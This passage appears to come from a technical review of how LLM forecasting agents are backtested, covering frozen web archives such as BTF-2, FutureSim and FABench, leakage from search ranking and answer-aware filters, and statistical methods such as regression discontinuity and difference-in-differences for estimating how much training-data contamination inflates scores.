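Date filters fail because web pages keep changing after the date a search engine has recorded for them. Testers can avoid this by saving copies of pages before the outcome is known. A copy saved on June 20 can't contain news of anything that happened in July, even if the publisher later changed the page. A *frozen archive* is a store of such copies that nobody updates. Models can search it long after the events, so testers get scores immediately, and a model tested next year can read the same pages as one tested today.

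### Saving pages while questions are open

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this kind from FutureSearch, the company that had criticized the 2024 claims of human-level forecasting. When the researchers created each of the 299 questions, they saved tens of thousands of web pages about it. Agents search and read these pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates an ordinary search engine.

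*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, BTF-2. It uses 1,417 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in the fall of 2025, before the events, and each question has an average of about 10,100 saved pages. An agent typically reads 5 to 20 pages in full and answers within six minutes, although some of the questions took 11 weeks to resolve.

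The best of four agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and the worst, based on Grok 4.20 Beta, had 0.165. The published breakdown of the scores implies that always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.20. When Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent twice on 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.130 both times.

The saved pages sometimes include material from after the start of a question's period. One question was whether Nigerian university staff would declare a new strike between October 15 and December 31, 2025. In the printed run, the agent read reports about union meetings on October 20. This isn't leakage if the forecast date is the day the pages were saved, but it would be unfair to compare the agent's forecast with one made on October 15.

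Three other designs appeared in 2026. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays three months of news one day at a time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) filters the live web instead of storing pages. FABench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues took the question about UK growth from, combines an archive with filtered web pages.

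| Design | What it stores | How it ranks results | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | About 10,100 web pages per question | Live Google search, limited to saved pages | Hindsight in the ranking |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million news articles | Word matching and a model trained by mid-2025 | Hints in questions written after the events |
| Agentic Time Machine | Nothing | Live Google search | Later text the filter misses, hints from what it removes, and the ranking |
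| FABench | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | Word matching for the archive, Google for the web | Later text on web pages, their ranking, and some questions written with outcomes visible |

### Ranking saved pages

A stored archive preserves web pages but not the search engine that ranked them. Wang and colleagues point out that RetroSearch takes Google's current results, in order, and drops every page outside the archive. Hindsight can therefore still affect the ranking, as RetroSearch's developers acknowledge. The same query can also return different results on different days.

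*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, found that its own frozen search service slightly favored research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did.

FABench ranks the documents in its archive with BM25, a formula that scores them by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. FABench counts word frequencies only in documents from before the forecast date. FutureSim combines word matching with a language model that compares meanings. That model finished training in mid-2025, so it couldn't have learned which stories would matter in early 2026. Both methods follow the advice of Paleka and colleagues.

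### Three months, one day at a time

A FutureSim run begins on December 24, 2025, with 330 open questions and an archive of 7.12 million articles. The environment gives the agent two actions, which are to submit or revise a forecast and to move to the next day. Moving on adds that day's articles to the archive and reveals the answers to any resolved questions and the agent's scores on them. About 244,000 articles arrive over the run. The agent can also search the news and keep notes, and the best agent took about 4,000 actions per run.

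The questions came from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, only about 3% of which led to a usable question. They have no fixed options, so when asked who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, for example, the agent has to come up with up to five names and give each a probability.

Goel and colleagues score each question with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

skill score = 1 − Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

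Here pᵢ is the probability given to answer *i*, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. In their example, the Seattle Seahawks win the Super Bowl. An agent that gave Seattle 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% scores

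1 − (0.55 − 1)² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725

An agent that gave the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20%, Seattle 15% and the 49ers 10% scores −0.075, even though it named the winner.

GPT-5.5 did best, giving the correct answer as its first choice on 25% of the questions. Three models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) scored below zero, so they would have done better by submitting nothing.

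Overconfidence can easily produce a negative score when few answers are right. If an agent gives one answer per question, always with probability *p*, and is right a share *q* of the time, its average score is 2pq − p². An agent that is right 25% of the time scores 0.06 if it assigns its answers a probability of 25%, but −0.06 if it assigns them 60%. Extra instructions and memory tools raised the other models' scores above zero, so the negative results partly reflect how Goel and colleagues ran the agents.

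The 25% also depends on how they selected the questions. They removed questions that models could answer confidently from searches limited to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026. The first filter makes the test harder, and the second removes some questions with wrong answer keys.

Writing questions from news reports has the problems described earlier, and FutureSim's resolution dates may also give clues to the outcomes. Goel and colleagues used models with web access to move each resolution date to the earliest day on which the answer could have been inferred. Agents can see a resolution date for every question. If they see the revised date, one soon after an election suggests a clear winner rather than weeks of coalition talks.

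The articles' dates are also slightly unclear, because the paper describes them in one place as the dates when a crawler saved the articles and in another as publication dates. If agents get articles by publication date, a copy saved a few days later could include updates.

The results suggest that GPT-5.5 hadn't memorized most of the answers. Its accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when no new articles arrived after the first day. When it forecast each question separately on the day before resolution, with all the news up to that point, its accuracy rose to 31.2%.

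### A filter that knows the answer

Agentic Time Machine lets agents search the current web but filters everything before they see it. One language model screens the search results and another screens the full pages. Both models' instructions include the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. They remove anything that dates from after the forecast date or that states or strongly implies the answer.

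The filter blocks most direct lookups. Chai and colleagues tested five models on 61 questions from FutureX, a live benchmark, that had resolved between January and April 2026. The models scored 48 to 69 out of 100 without the filter and 23 to 35 with it. On a question about the highest price of Apple's shares on January 23, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three unfiltered runs. With the filter, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40. The unfiltered models had no date limit, so the drop doesn't show how much a normal date-limited backtest leaks.

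A filter that is given the correct answer can also block legitimate predictions that turned out to be right. One question was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, which it did. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published predictions that included the film. The filter blocked the article for strongly implying the answer, although a forecaster at the time could have read it. If the film had not been nominated, the same article might have passed, because it would not have implied the correct answer.

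This tilts the evidence. Suppose 12 previews appeared before an announcement, eight predicting a nomination and four predicting none, and the filter wrongly removes half of the correct ones.

| Invented example | Predict a nomination | Predict none | Share predicting a nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All previews | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| After filtering, film nominated | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| After filtering, film not nominated | 8 | 2 | 80% |

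Either way, the evidence shifts away from the truth, so an agent that relies on it will score worse than it should. But the shift also contains information about the outcome, so an agent trained in this environment could learn to forecast the opposite of what the remaining articles suggest. The filter replaces each blocked page with an "access restricted" message, which could also become a clue.

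Chai and colleagues checked 300 of the filter's decisions against labels assigned without knowledge of those decisions. The filter caught all 41 leaks among the full pages and 24 of 26 among the search results, but 14 of the 55 full pages it blocked were safe. They argue that blocking too much is the better error, because a single leaked answer ends the forecasting task, while an agent can usually replace a lost article, as it did in the *Bugonia* case by finding similar predictions elsewhere. That is a good reason to make the filter strict, but not to show it the answer. Chai and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrongly blocked pages pointed toward the correct outcome, which would show how much the filter skews the evidence in practice.

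### A reviewer that sees only the page

When an agent using FABench requests ten results, five come from the archive and up to five from a live search with a date limit. A language model reviews each web page before the agent receives it. The model receives the page's text, address and date, but not the question or answer. It removes menus and lists of related articles, then judges whether the remaining text was public before July 1, 2026. The agent doesn't receive pages that contain later information or whose timing remains unclear. It also doesn't receive the search engine's titles and summaries, because these may reflect later events.

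This reviewer would probably have passed the *Variety* article. But like the classifier in Murphy's system, it withholds old articles that someone later updated with the outcome. Articles about events that never happened are more likely to stay unchanged and pass, so what the agent can read still depends somewhat on the outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in claiming that their screening can't bias the evidence.

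In the runs that used only web search, the reviewer model withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages it checked. To estimate its errors, Wang and colleagues had the same model recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of these pages. The second review found later information in 14 pages (0.5%) that had passed the first.

This check can't find mistakes that the model makes both times, and no person labeled the pages. The 14 pages it did find came from searches on only 100 questions, so they could have affected as many as 14 of those questions.

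### What reading adds to the scores

Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the same 287 questions with no tools, with the archive, with screened web pages, and with both the archive and the web pages. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
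| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Using both sources raised scores by an average of 3.4 points, and the archive alone provided nearly four fifths of that gain. The archived pages predate July 1, so later text can't explain that part of the gain. One question was whether South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate in July. Without tools, the models put the chance of a hold at 60% to 83% because the bank had held the rate many times in a row. After reading about a split vote and rising inflation, none put it above 30%, and the bank raised the rate.

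Models did better with web pages than with the archive, by an average of 0.9 points on the questions that every model answered. That difference is a rough upper limit on how much the reviewer's mistakes helped, because web pages also contain legitimate information that a news archive lacks, such as company announcements. The limit would be too low if the web pages were otherwise less useful than the archive.

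For some questions, the web results show no sign of hindsight. Before Disney's live-action *Moana* opened, industry forecasts put its first-weekend earnings well above $56.6 million. The models gave this a 72% to 99% chance in every setting. The film earned $43.1 million, and strong leakage would have corrected the models' mistake.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with Polymarket prices from just before July 1, using the 54 questions that matched a market. Without tools, every model did 1.8 to 10.8 points worse than the market. With both sources, six of the eight models finished between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Wang and colleagues describe the leading agents as on par with the market.

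The small number of questions weakens the comparison, and so does the light trading in many of the markets. Half of the markets taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in trading over their lifetimes, so their prices may reflect the views of only a few people. Matching these markets doesn't show that a model can match a busy one.

Hindsight may also have influenced some of the 287 questions. Models wrote 56 questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of their 21 questions on health, while able to search the current web, where the outcomes were visible. Wang and colleagues disclose this, but their comparison table still marks FABench as written without sight of the outcomes. The share of "yes" answers was 62% both in the first four subjects and overall, so there is no obvious bias toward "yes", but the models could still have favored events that became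 newsworthy. Wang and colleagues chose the Wikipedia articles at the same stage, so hindsight may have affected the background material too.

### Could the models have known the outcomes?

All four designs assume that the models' training ended before the forecast date, which is hard to confirm for FABench. Only Qwen3.6-35B was available before July 1, and developers state a training cutoff for just three of the eight models. OpenAI collected some training data for one of those three, GPT-6 Astra, as late as August.

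Wang and colleagues infer from the models' scores without tools that no model appears to know the outcomes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 55.0, which is strong evidence against its having memorized many of them. A model that would have scored 53.5 without memorized outcomes would have scored about 67 if it had memorized half of them.

It is only weak evidence against the model remembering a few outcomes. The same model would need to know only 18 of the 287 outcomes, if they were of average difficulty, to rise from 53.5 to 55.0. A gain of that size could reorder the five leading models, which finished within 1.2 points of each other. Opus also has the latest stated cutoff of the eight models, June 2026, so its lead without tools could come from more recent knowledge, leaked outcomes or greater ability.

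An earlier FABench set, with forecast dates in March 2026, gives similar evidence. On 110 questions that resolved by the end of April, models without tools scored 57.0 to 58.4, while always stating the base rate scored 57.0. But those runs didn't use the models that led the July test.

The answers to a few questions leaked in a way that no archive could prevent. One question was whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July, and Kimi K3 was among the models answering. Wang and colleagues also cite a question about whether GPT-6 would be released by September 30. A model that can identify itself has a strong hint about the answer, and the software that ran the GPT models also gave them the current date. The paper doesn't show that any model used these clues, and one such question could change a score by only about 0.1 points.

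### Why each set expires

A stored archive becomes too old to test new models as they train on later text. By April 2026, most leading models had training cutoffs after the original Bench to the Future questions. BTF-2 was already too old for Claude Opus 4.7 when Liptay and colleagues published it that month. The model had a January 2026 cutoff, and its forecasts appeared to use information from after October 2025. FutureSim's questions, which end in March 2026, are too old for GPT-6 Astra.

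To replace BTF-2, someone has to save pages for each new question while it is still open. FABench avoids this by using a news archive that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web, collects continuously for other purposes. Wang and colleagues can therefore choose a past forecast date and build the questions afterward. They still have to wait for enough events to resolve after the newest model's cutoff. Questions with a July 1 forecast date resolved through mid-September, so a model with a late June cutoff could not have had a full score before then.

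Scores from successive question sets also can't be compared directly. The top score was 0.119 on BTF-2 and is 0.116 on FutureSearch's BTF-3, but BTF-3 has different questions (2,386 in all), including numerical ones. Testers can connect two sets by running older models on the newer one, but some of the apparent progress would then come from the newer models' more recent background knowledge.

### Do replayed scores match live ones?

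The best check would be to have the same agent forecast the same questions twice, once while they were open and again from the archive. BTF-2 comes fairly close. Liptay and colleagues gave four models research summaries gathered from the live web for the original forecasts. They then had agents based on the same models do their own research in the archive. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

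| Model | Summaries from the live web | Own research in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.163 | 0.165 |

Of the four models, only Opus did clearly better with the archive. If hindsight in RetroSearch's ranking revealed much about the outcomes, the other three should have clearly improved too. Liptay and colleagues plausibly attribute Opus's improvement to better research, but a model that searches well might also benefit most from a ranking influenced by later events.

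*OWE-Bench* compares a model more directly with market prices, using 150 resolved Polymarket questions. The model matched the market's accuracy when it used search results from the benchmark's frozen service. With only a publication-date filter on the search, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, most likely because later text got through the filter. The result suggests that freezing the pages removed most of that advantage.

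Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between Agentic Time Machine's replayed scores and scores on FutureX's live leaderboard. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 11 data points come from only five methods, four of them built on GPT-5.4, and repeated runs of a method share one live score. The live scores also all come from a single week in May 2026.

Wildman and colleagues reported that the original Bench to the Future gave results comparable to live forecasts. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that RetroSearch also gave results comparable to live ones on 89 research tasks that weren't forecasts. Both papers come from FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools and has an interest in its test being accurate.

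Repeated use can also make a replay misleading. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes testing each change to its forecaster on 1,907 questions within hours, for about $2,000 a run. When developers keep the changes that improve the score, they gradually fit the forecaster to those outcomes, even if no model ever sees them. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test. When it published the post, its forecaster ranked first among 163 bots in the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, so at least some of the improvement carried over to questions whose outcomes were still unknown.

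## Estimating how much of a score is leakage

Even with a frozen archive, a model may have trained on some of the outcomes. Testers then need to know how much that improved its score.

The usual check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, testers suspect leakage. If the scores are about equal, they tend to trust the backtest. Zhang and Stadie show that either conclusion can be wrong.

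They also ran a version of the check in which leakage should have been impossible. For each of five leading models, they took several hundred ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, split them into an older and a newer half, and measured how much each forecast improved on the crowd's Brier score. Four of the models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and so had questions from the shortest period, did better by 0.017, which could easily be chance.

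Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model whose training ended in January 2025 has current information about politics and markets for questions that resolve that spring. For questions that resolve a year later, much of that information is out of date. The model's scores therefore get worse the longer after the cutoff a question resolves, even if its training data contained no outcomes.

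When they limited all five models to questions that resolved from March 2, 2026 onward, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They take this as support for the stated cutoffs, reasoning that a model trained on data from after its stated cutoff would have kept its gap. But this check would miss a cutoff that was stated slightly too early. GPT-5.5 has a stated cutoff of December 1, 2025. If its training data had run through February 2026, the leaked questions would have been those from January and February, which the new limit removed.

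The evidence is stronger for GPT-5. Qian and colleagues found that its knowledge of financial facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff, so its gap is very unlikely to come from memory. But recency may not explain the whole gap, because the mix of questions and the quality of the crowd's forecasts could also have changed. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem for trading tests, where market conditions differ before and after a cutoff, so a drop in performance alone can't show memorization.

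### One gap with two explanations

Zhang and Stadie prove that the problem can't be solved by collecting more scores. Let *g* be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution date, so that *g* is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Then

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

Here *m* is the average loss that testers observe, such as a Brier score. The honest loss *m₀* is what the same model would have scored using only legitimate information, and *L* is how much leakage lowers that loss. After the cutoff, *L* is zero, so testers observe *m₀*. Before the cutoff, they observe only *m₀* − *L*.

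Two invented models, Aspen and Birch, show why this matters.

| Brier score (invented figures) | Aspen | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, after the cutoff | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Observed, before the cutoff | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Honest, before the cutoff | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Inflation from leakage | 0.04 | 0 |

Aspen memorized outcomes and gained nothing from more recent background knowledge, while Birch memorized no outcomes but had more recent background knowledge for the older questions. Testers see only the top two rows, which are identical.

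Equal scores before and after the cutoff are just as ambiguous. If the older questions were harder, a model might score 0.22 on them without leakage, and leakage of 0.04 would lower that to 0.18, the same as its score on questions after the cutoff.

Without further assumptions, the inflation could be anything from zero to 1 minus the observed loss before the cutoff. For Aspen and Birch, that is a range of 0 to 0.86. The upper end is implausible because, without leaked outcomes, the model would have to be certain and wrong on every question. If testers assume that it would have done at least as well as answering 50% to every question, the range narrows to 0 to 0.11. That is still far too wide to be useful, and adding questions wouldn't narrow it.

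Published results often leave it unclear how much of a drop in scores comes from leakage. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set. The paper attributes this to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the scores can't show how much each contributed.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed a great deal on questions from after their training cutoffs. Claude Opus, for example, fell from second place to ninth. The paper attributes the change to contamination. However, there were only 94 of these later questions, and 46 of them were not in the original set of 208, so chance and differences between the questions probably explain some of the change.

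*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) makes the opposite inference, that memory was not the source of GPT-4.1's performance. The model proposed research questions in astronomy, and the researchers checked whether later papers answered them. The share answered was 14.7% for periods inside the model's training data and 16.0% afterward. Similar rates can't establish that memory wasn't the source, but the paper also has a better argument, that the questions were too broad for memorized details to help.

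### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To tell Aspen from Birch, testers need some independent information about the honest loss before the cutoff. The cutoff date is one source, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorized outcomes should stop at the cutoff. *Regression discontinuity*, a method from economics, uses this difference. Testers fit one trend to the scores before the cutoff and another to those after it, then check whether the two trends meet at the cutoff.

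In this invented example, the columns are months before or after the cutoff.

| Brier score | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Recency and leakage | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.195 |

If recency is the only effect, both trends reach 0.180 at the cutoff, so there is no jump. If there is also leakage, the earlier trend reaches 0.140 at the cutoff and the later one starts at 0.180, so leakage accounts for the jump of 0.040. Comparing the averages before and after the cutoff would have given 0.060, because that difference also includes 0.020 from recency.

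The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, such as the type of question. It also measures leakage only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff. Extending the estimate to older questions also requires assuming what the loss on them would have been without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the estimated correction was positive or negative depending on the shape of the curve they fitted.

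A real jump may also understate leakage. Reporters and analysts keep writing about an event for months, so a model has seen less text about outcomes from just before its cutoff than about older ones, which makes the jump smaller. Questions that are practically settled before they resolve, such as who will win an election with one-sided polls, also shrink the jump, because a model can legitimately get them right after its cutoff.

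The cutoff date can be wrong too. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. A test for a jump in December 2023 would probably not detect one, even if the model had memorized many earlier outcomes.

### Subtracting a clean model's change

*Difference-in-differences* compares the model under investigation with a control model that answers the same questions but has not trained on their outcomes. The control model's scores may still change between the older and newer questions, because the questions get harder or its knowledge goes out of date. Testers subtract that change from the change in the investigated model's scores.

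Suppose the target model's Brier score worsens from 0.13 before its cutoff to 0.19 after it, a change of 0.06, while a clean control's score on the same questions worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, a change of 0.02. The estimated leakage is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the target's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17.

The control doesn't have to be as good as the target, since a constant difference cancels out, but without leakage its scores must change by the same amount as the target's. An old, weak model might score 0.23 on both sides because all the questions are equally distant from its training data. Using it as the control would give an estimate of 0.06, which counts the effect of the target's more recent training data as leakage.

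Zhang and Stadie demonstrate this with Qwen3.5-35B, comparing questions that resolved before and after July 2025. The raw gap between the two groups was 0.060. They had chosen GPT-5 in advance as the control, over one other candidate, because its forecasts were closer to Qwen's on questions from after July 2025, whose outcomes neither candidate could have learned in training. With GPT-5 as the control, the estimate fell to 0.020. With GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, it was 0.055.

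The demonstration is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval for the GPT-3.5 estimate runs from −0.028 to 0.151, so the estimate would mislead only a tester who ignored the uncertainty. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modern model and the other candidate for the control, gave an estimate of 0.050, almost as high as the one from GPT-3.5. Switching between two reasonable controls therefore changed the estimate nearly as much as switching from a good control to a bad one.

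A mismatched control can also hide leakage. With GPT-5 as the control, the estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, at −0.034 and −0.031, which taken literally would mean that leaked outcomes made those models worse. Zhang and Stadie suggest, more plausibly, that GPT-5's scores changed too much. Its cutoff is September 2024, so it was fairly up to date for questions from early 2025 and increasingly out of date for later ones. Such a mismatch is hard to avoid, because a clean control usually needs an earlier cutoff than the target, which gives it a different recency pattern.

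### Asking the same question in different words

A tester with no reliable cutoff and no suitable control can still check the forecast errors for signs that the model remembers outcomes. The tester asks the model several paraphrases of each question and averages the answers to reduce the effect of wording. Suppose the forecast without memory would always be 50%, and partial memory moves it halfway to the outcome. The model then gives 75% for events that happen and 25% for those that don't. Every event with a 75% forecast happens, so the forecasts are underconfident, which calibrated forecasts made without memory would not be.

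This can reveal leakage but can't measure it. If *w* is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that memory moves a forecast, as in the formula for partial memory, the signal is proportional to *w*(1 − *w*). It is zero when the model remembers nothing, and also when it remembers everything, because perfect forecasts have no errors to examine. The signal is equally strong at *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.8, although inflation is 36% of its maximum at 0.2 and 96% at 0.8.

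Overconfidence pushes the signal in the opposite direction, so testers have to correct for it first. When Zhang and Stadie tried the test on Qwen3.5, the overall result was significant with one correction method but not with another, so they treat the test as a supplementary check.

### Four models at their own cutoffs

Zhang and Stadie then combined the two methods to look for jumps in the scores of four deployed models. For each model, they compared scores in the 90 days before and after its stated cutoff, and subtracted the change in two control models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The controls' own cutoffs are in January 2026, so their memory should not change suddenly at any of the dates tested. A positive result indicates leakage.

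| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump in Brier score (95% interval) | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant, but the test could have missed sizeable ones. The detection limit is the jump size the test would detect 80% of the time. The inflation from 64 planted documents per question, 0.063, is below the limit for three of the four models. Leakage of 0.04, twice the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025, could have gone undetected in all four.

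The controls also have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorized many of the same outcomes as the targets. If so, subtracting their scores removes some of the leakage from the estimate.

The July 2025 comparison could also miss leakage. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have trained on outcomes from both sides of the split. Leakage that raised scores equally on both sides would not change the difference between them.

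### The jump in GPT-5.5

A better control was available for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes existed, including some from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, so these forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions after the outcomes were known and compared its scores with the archived ones. GPT-5.5's score relative to the older models was 0.078 better for outcomes before its cutoff than for outcomes after it, with an interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

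Recency is unlikely to explain the jump. GPT-5.5's advantage would have to shrink by 0.026 a month to bring the lower end of the interval down to zero. On questions after the cutoff, where there is no leakage, it shrank by about 0.0015 a month. The jump was also significant with windows of 60 days (0.087) and 120 days (0.061) on each side of the cutoff.

Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff, which makes the estimate less reliable. The same method also found a significant jump of 0.030 on April 1, 2026, a date with no cutoff, and related checks on another model gave false jumps of up to 0.048. The intervals evidently don't capture all the uncertainty. Even the lower end of the GPT-5.5 interval is larger than any of these false jumps, so the result is fairly good evidence of leakage, though its exact size is much less certain.

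Zhang and Stadie call the result a contamination "footprint" because a jump can include more than memorized answers. In the planted-leakage experiment, the informed twin's lean toward "no" hurt its forecasts after the cutoff, which widened the gap between the two periods. The measured jump was 0.052, but the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's measured advantage could therefore overcorrect.

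They also say that the result is not an accusation against OpenAI. A model trained on the news will naturally remember some of it, so the jump doesn't show that OpenAI trained on ForecastBench's questions or did anything improper. It does mean that testers shouldn't trust GPT-5.5's scores on questions from shortly before December 2025.

### A check on coding problems

Zhang and Stadie checked their method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems dated by contest, where others had already reported leakage. After they subtracted the change in newer models, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9.0 percentage points higher on problems from before its October 2023 cutoff than on those from after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher on problems from before its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

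DeepSeek-R1 may not have been a suitable control. Zhang and Stadie list it among the models with cutoffs later than every problem, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives its cutoff as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's. This seems to have made little difference, since the estimate for GPT-4o was 8.6 points with only DeepSeek-R1 as the control and 9.4 with only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

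The test was less successful on four newer models. Three had no significant jump at their own cutoffs, and GPT-5 had a jump of −11.9 points. Leakage can't plausibly explain a negative jump that large. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the control models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, which violates the method's main assumption. The resulting error is larger than either of the two detections, so a jump needs support from other dates and other controls before it counts as leakage.

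### Exposure without a drop

*Test of Time* shows that the way questions are written can also remove the usual sign of leakage, a drop in accuracy on material from after a model's training cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers. They tested eight models on questions from papers dated before and after each model's cutoff. Accuracy rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

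On one set of fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of the same kind of papers, the accuracy of three models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after their cutoffs. On another set, the accuracy of three models fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Rewording LiveCodeBench's problems also removed the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the same solutions still worked.

The test closest to forecasting used multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. A model reworded the questions but left the options alone.

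| Change in accuracy after the cutoff | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

The drop shrank or disappeared for all three models, but most of it remained for GPT-4o mini. Rewording may do less to stop a model from recalling an event than to stop it from recalling the source of a theorem, because the model can learn the same outcome from many differently worded articles. A language model also wrote Daily Oracle's forecasting questions, and GPT-4's accuracy on them still fell faster after its cutoff.

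The researchers used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, to confirm that a model can be exposed to a source without any visible drop. They chose 40 papers from that data and estimated which training documents most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 18% of the model-written ones. They stress that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

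A flat profile doesn't show inflation either, since having read a paper may not help much with a long derivation. Zhang and Stadie respond to the study by arguing that rewording a question makes models rely less on memory, which reduces both the inflation and the drop after the cutoff. If so, scores on reworded questions may be less inflated, but a flat profile alone can't prove it. The researchers also suggest that newer papers may have produced easier questions, which would hide a drop by raising scores after the cutoff.

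### Remembering outcomes and benefiting from them

Testers can also measure memorization directly, but they need the right baseline. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 50%. Models that could not have learned most of the outcomes scored as high as 64%, apparently from general associations with dates. Seven ordinary models scored 66% to 83%. All seven seem to have memorized outcomes if guessing is the baseline, but the lowest score is only two points above the 64% reached without most of that knowledge.

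Clear evidence that a model remembers outcomes doesn't show how much memory improved its forecasts. In Arunkumar and colleagues' growth forecasts, the apparent benefit of later training data depended on which year the researchers left out. Without 2021, every model with later data did slightly worse than the clean one. Without 2020, none did worse and most did better, by up to 7.7%. A backtest that covers one unusual period could therefore suggest either that later data helps or that it doesn't.

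### What a backtest should report

A careful backtest should give readers enough information to judge the correction as well as the score:

- **The cutoff.** State where the date comes from, and show how the estimate changes if it moves by a month or more. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's knowledge directly with dated facts from the same field, and repeating the measurement whenever the model changes.
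- **The reference.** Name the control model and the evidence that it is clean and has a similar recency pattern. Report results for every reasonable control, since the estimate for Qwen3.5 ranged from 0.020 to 0.050 between two of them.
- **False dates.** Run the same test at dates with no cutoff, and report the largest jump it finds there.
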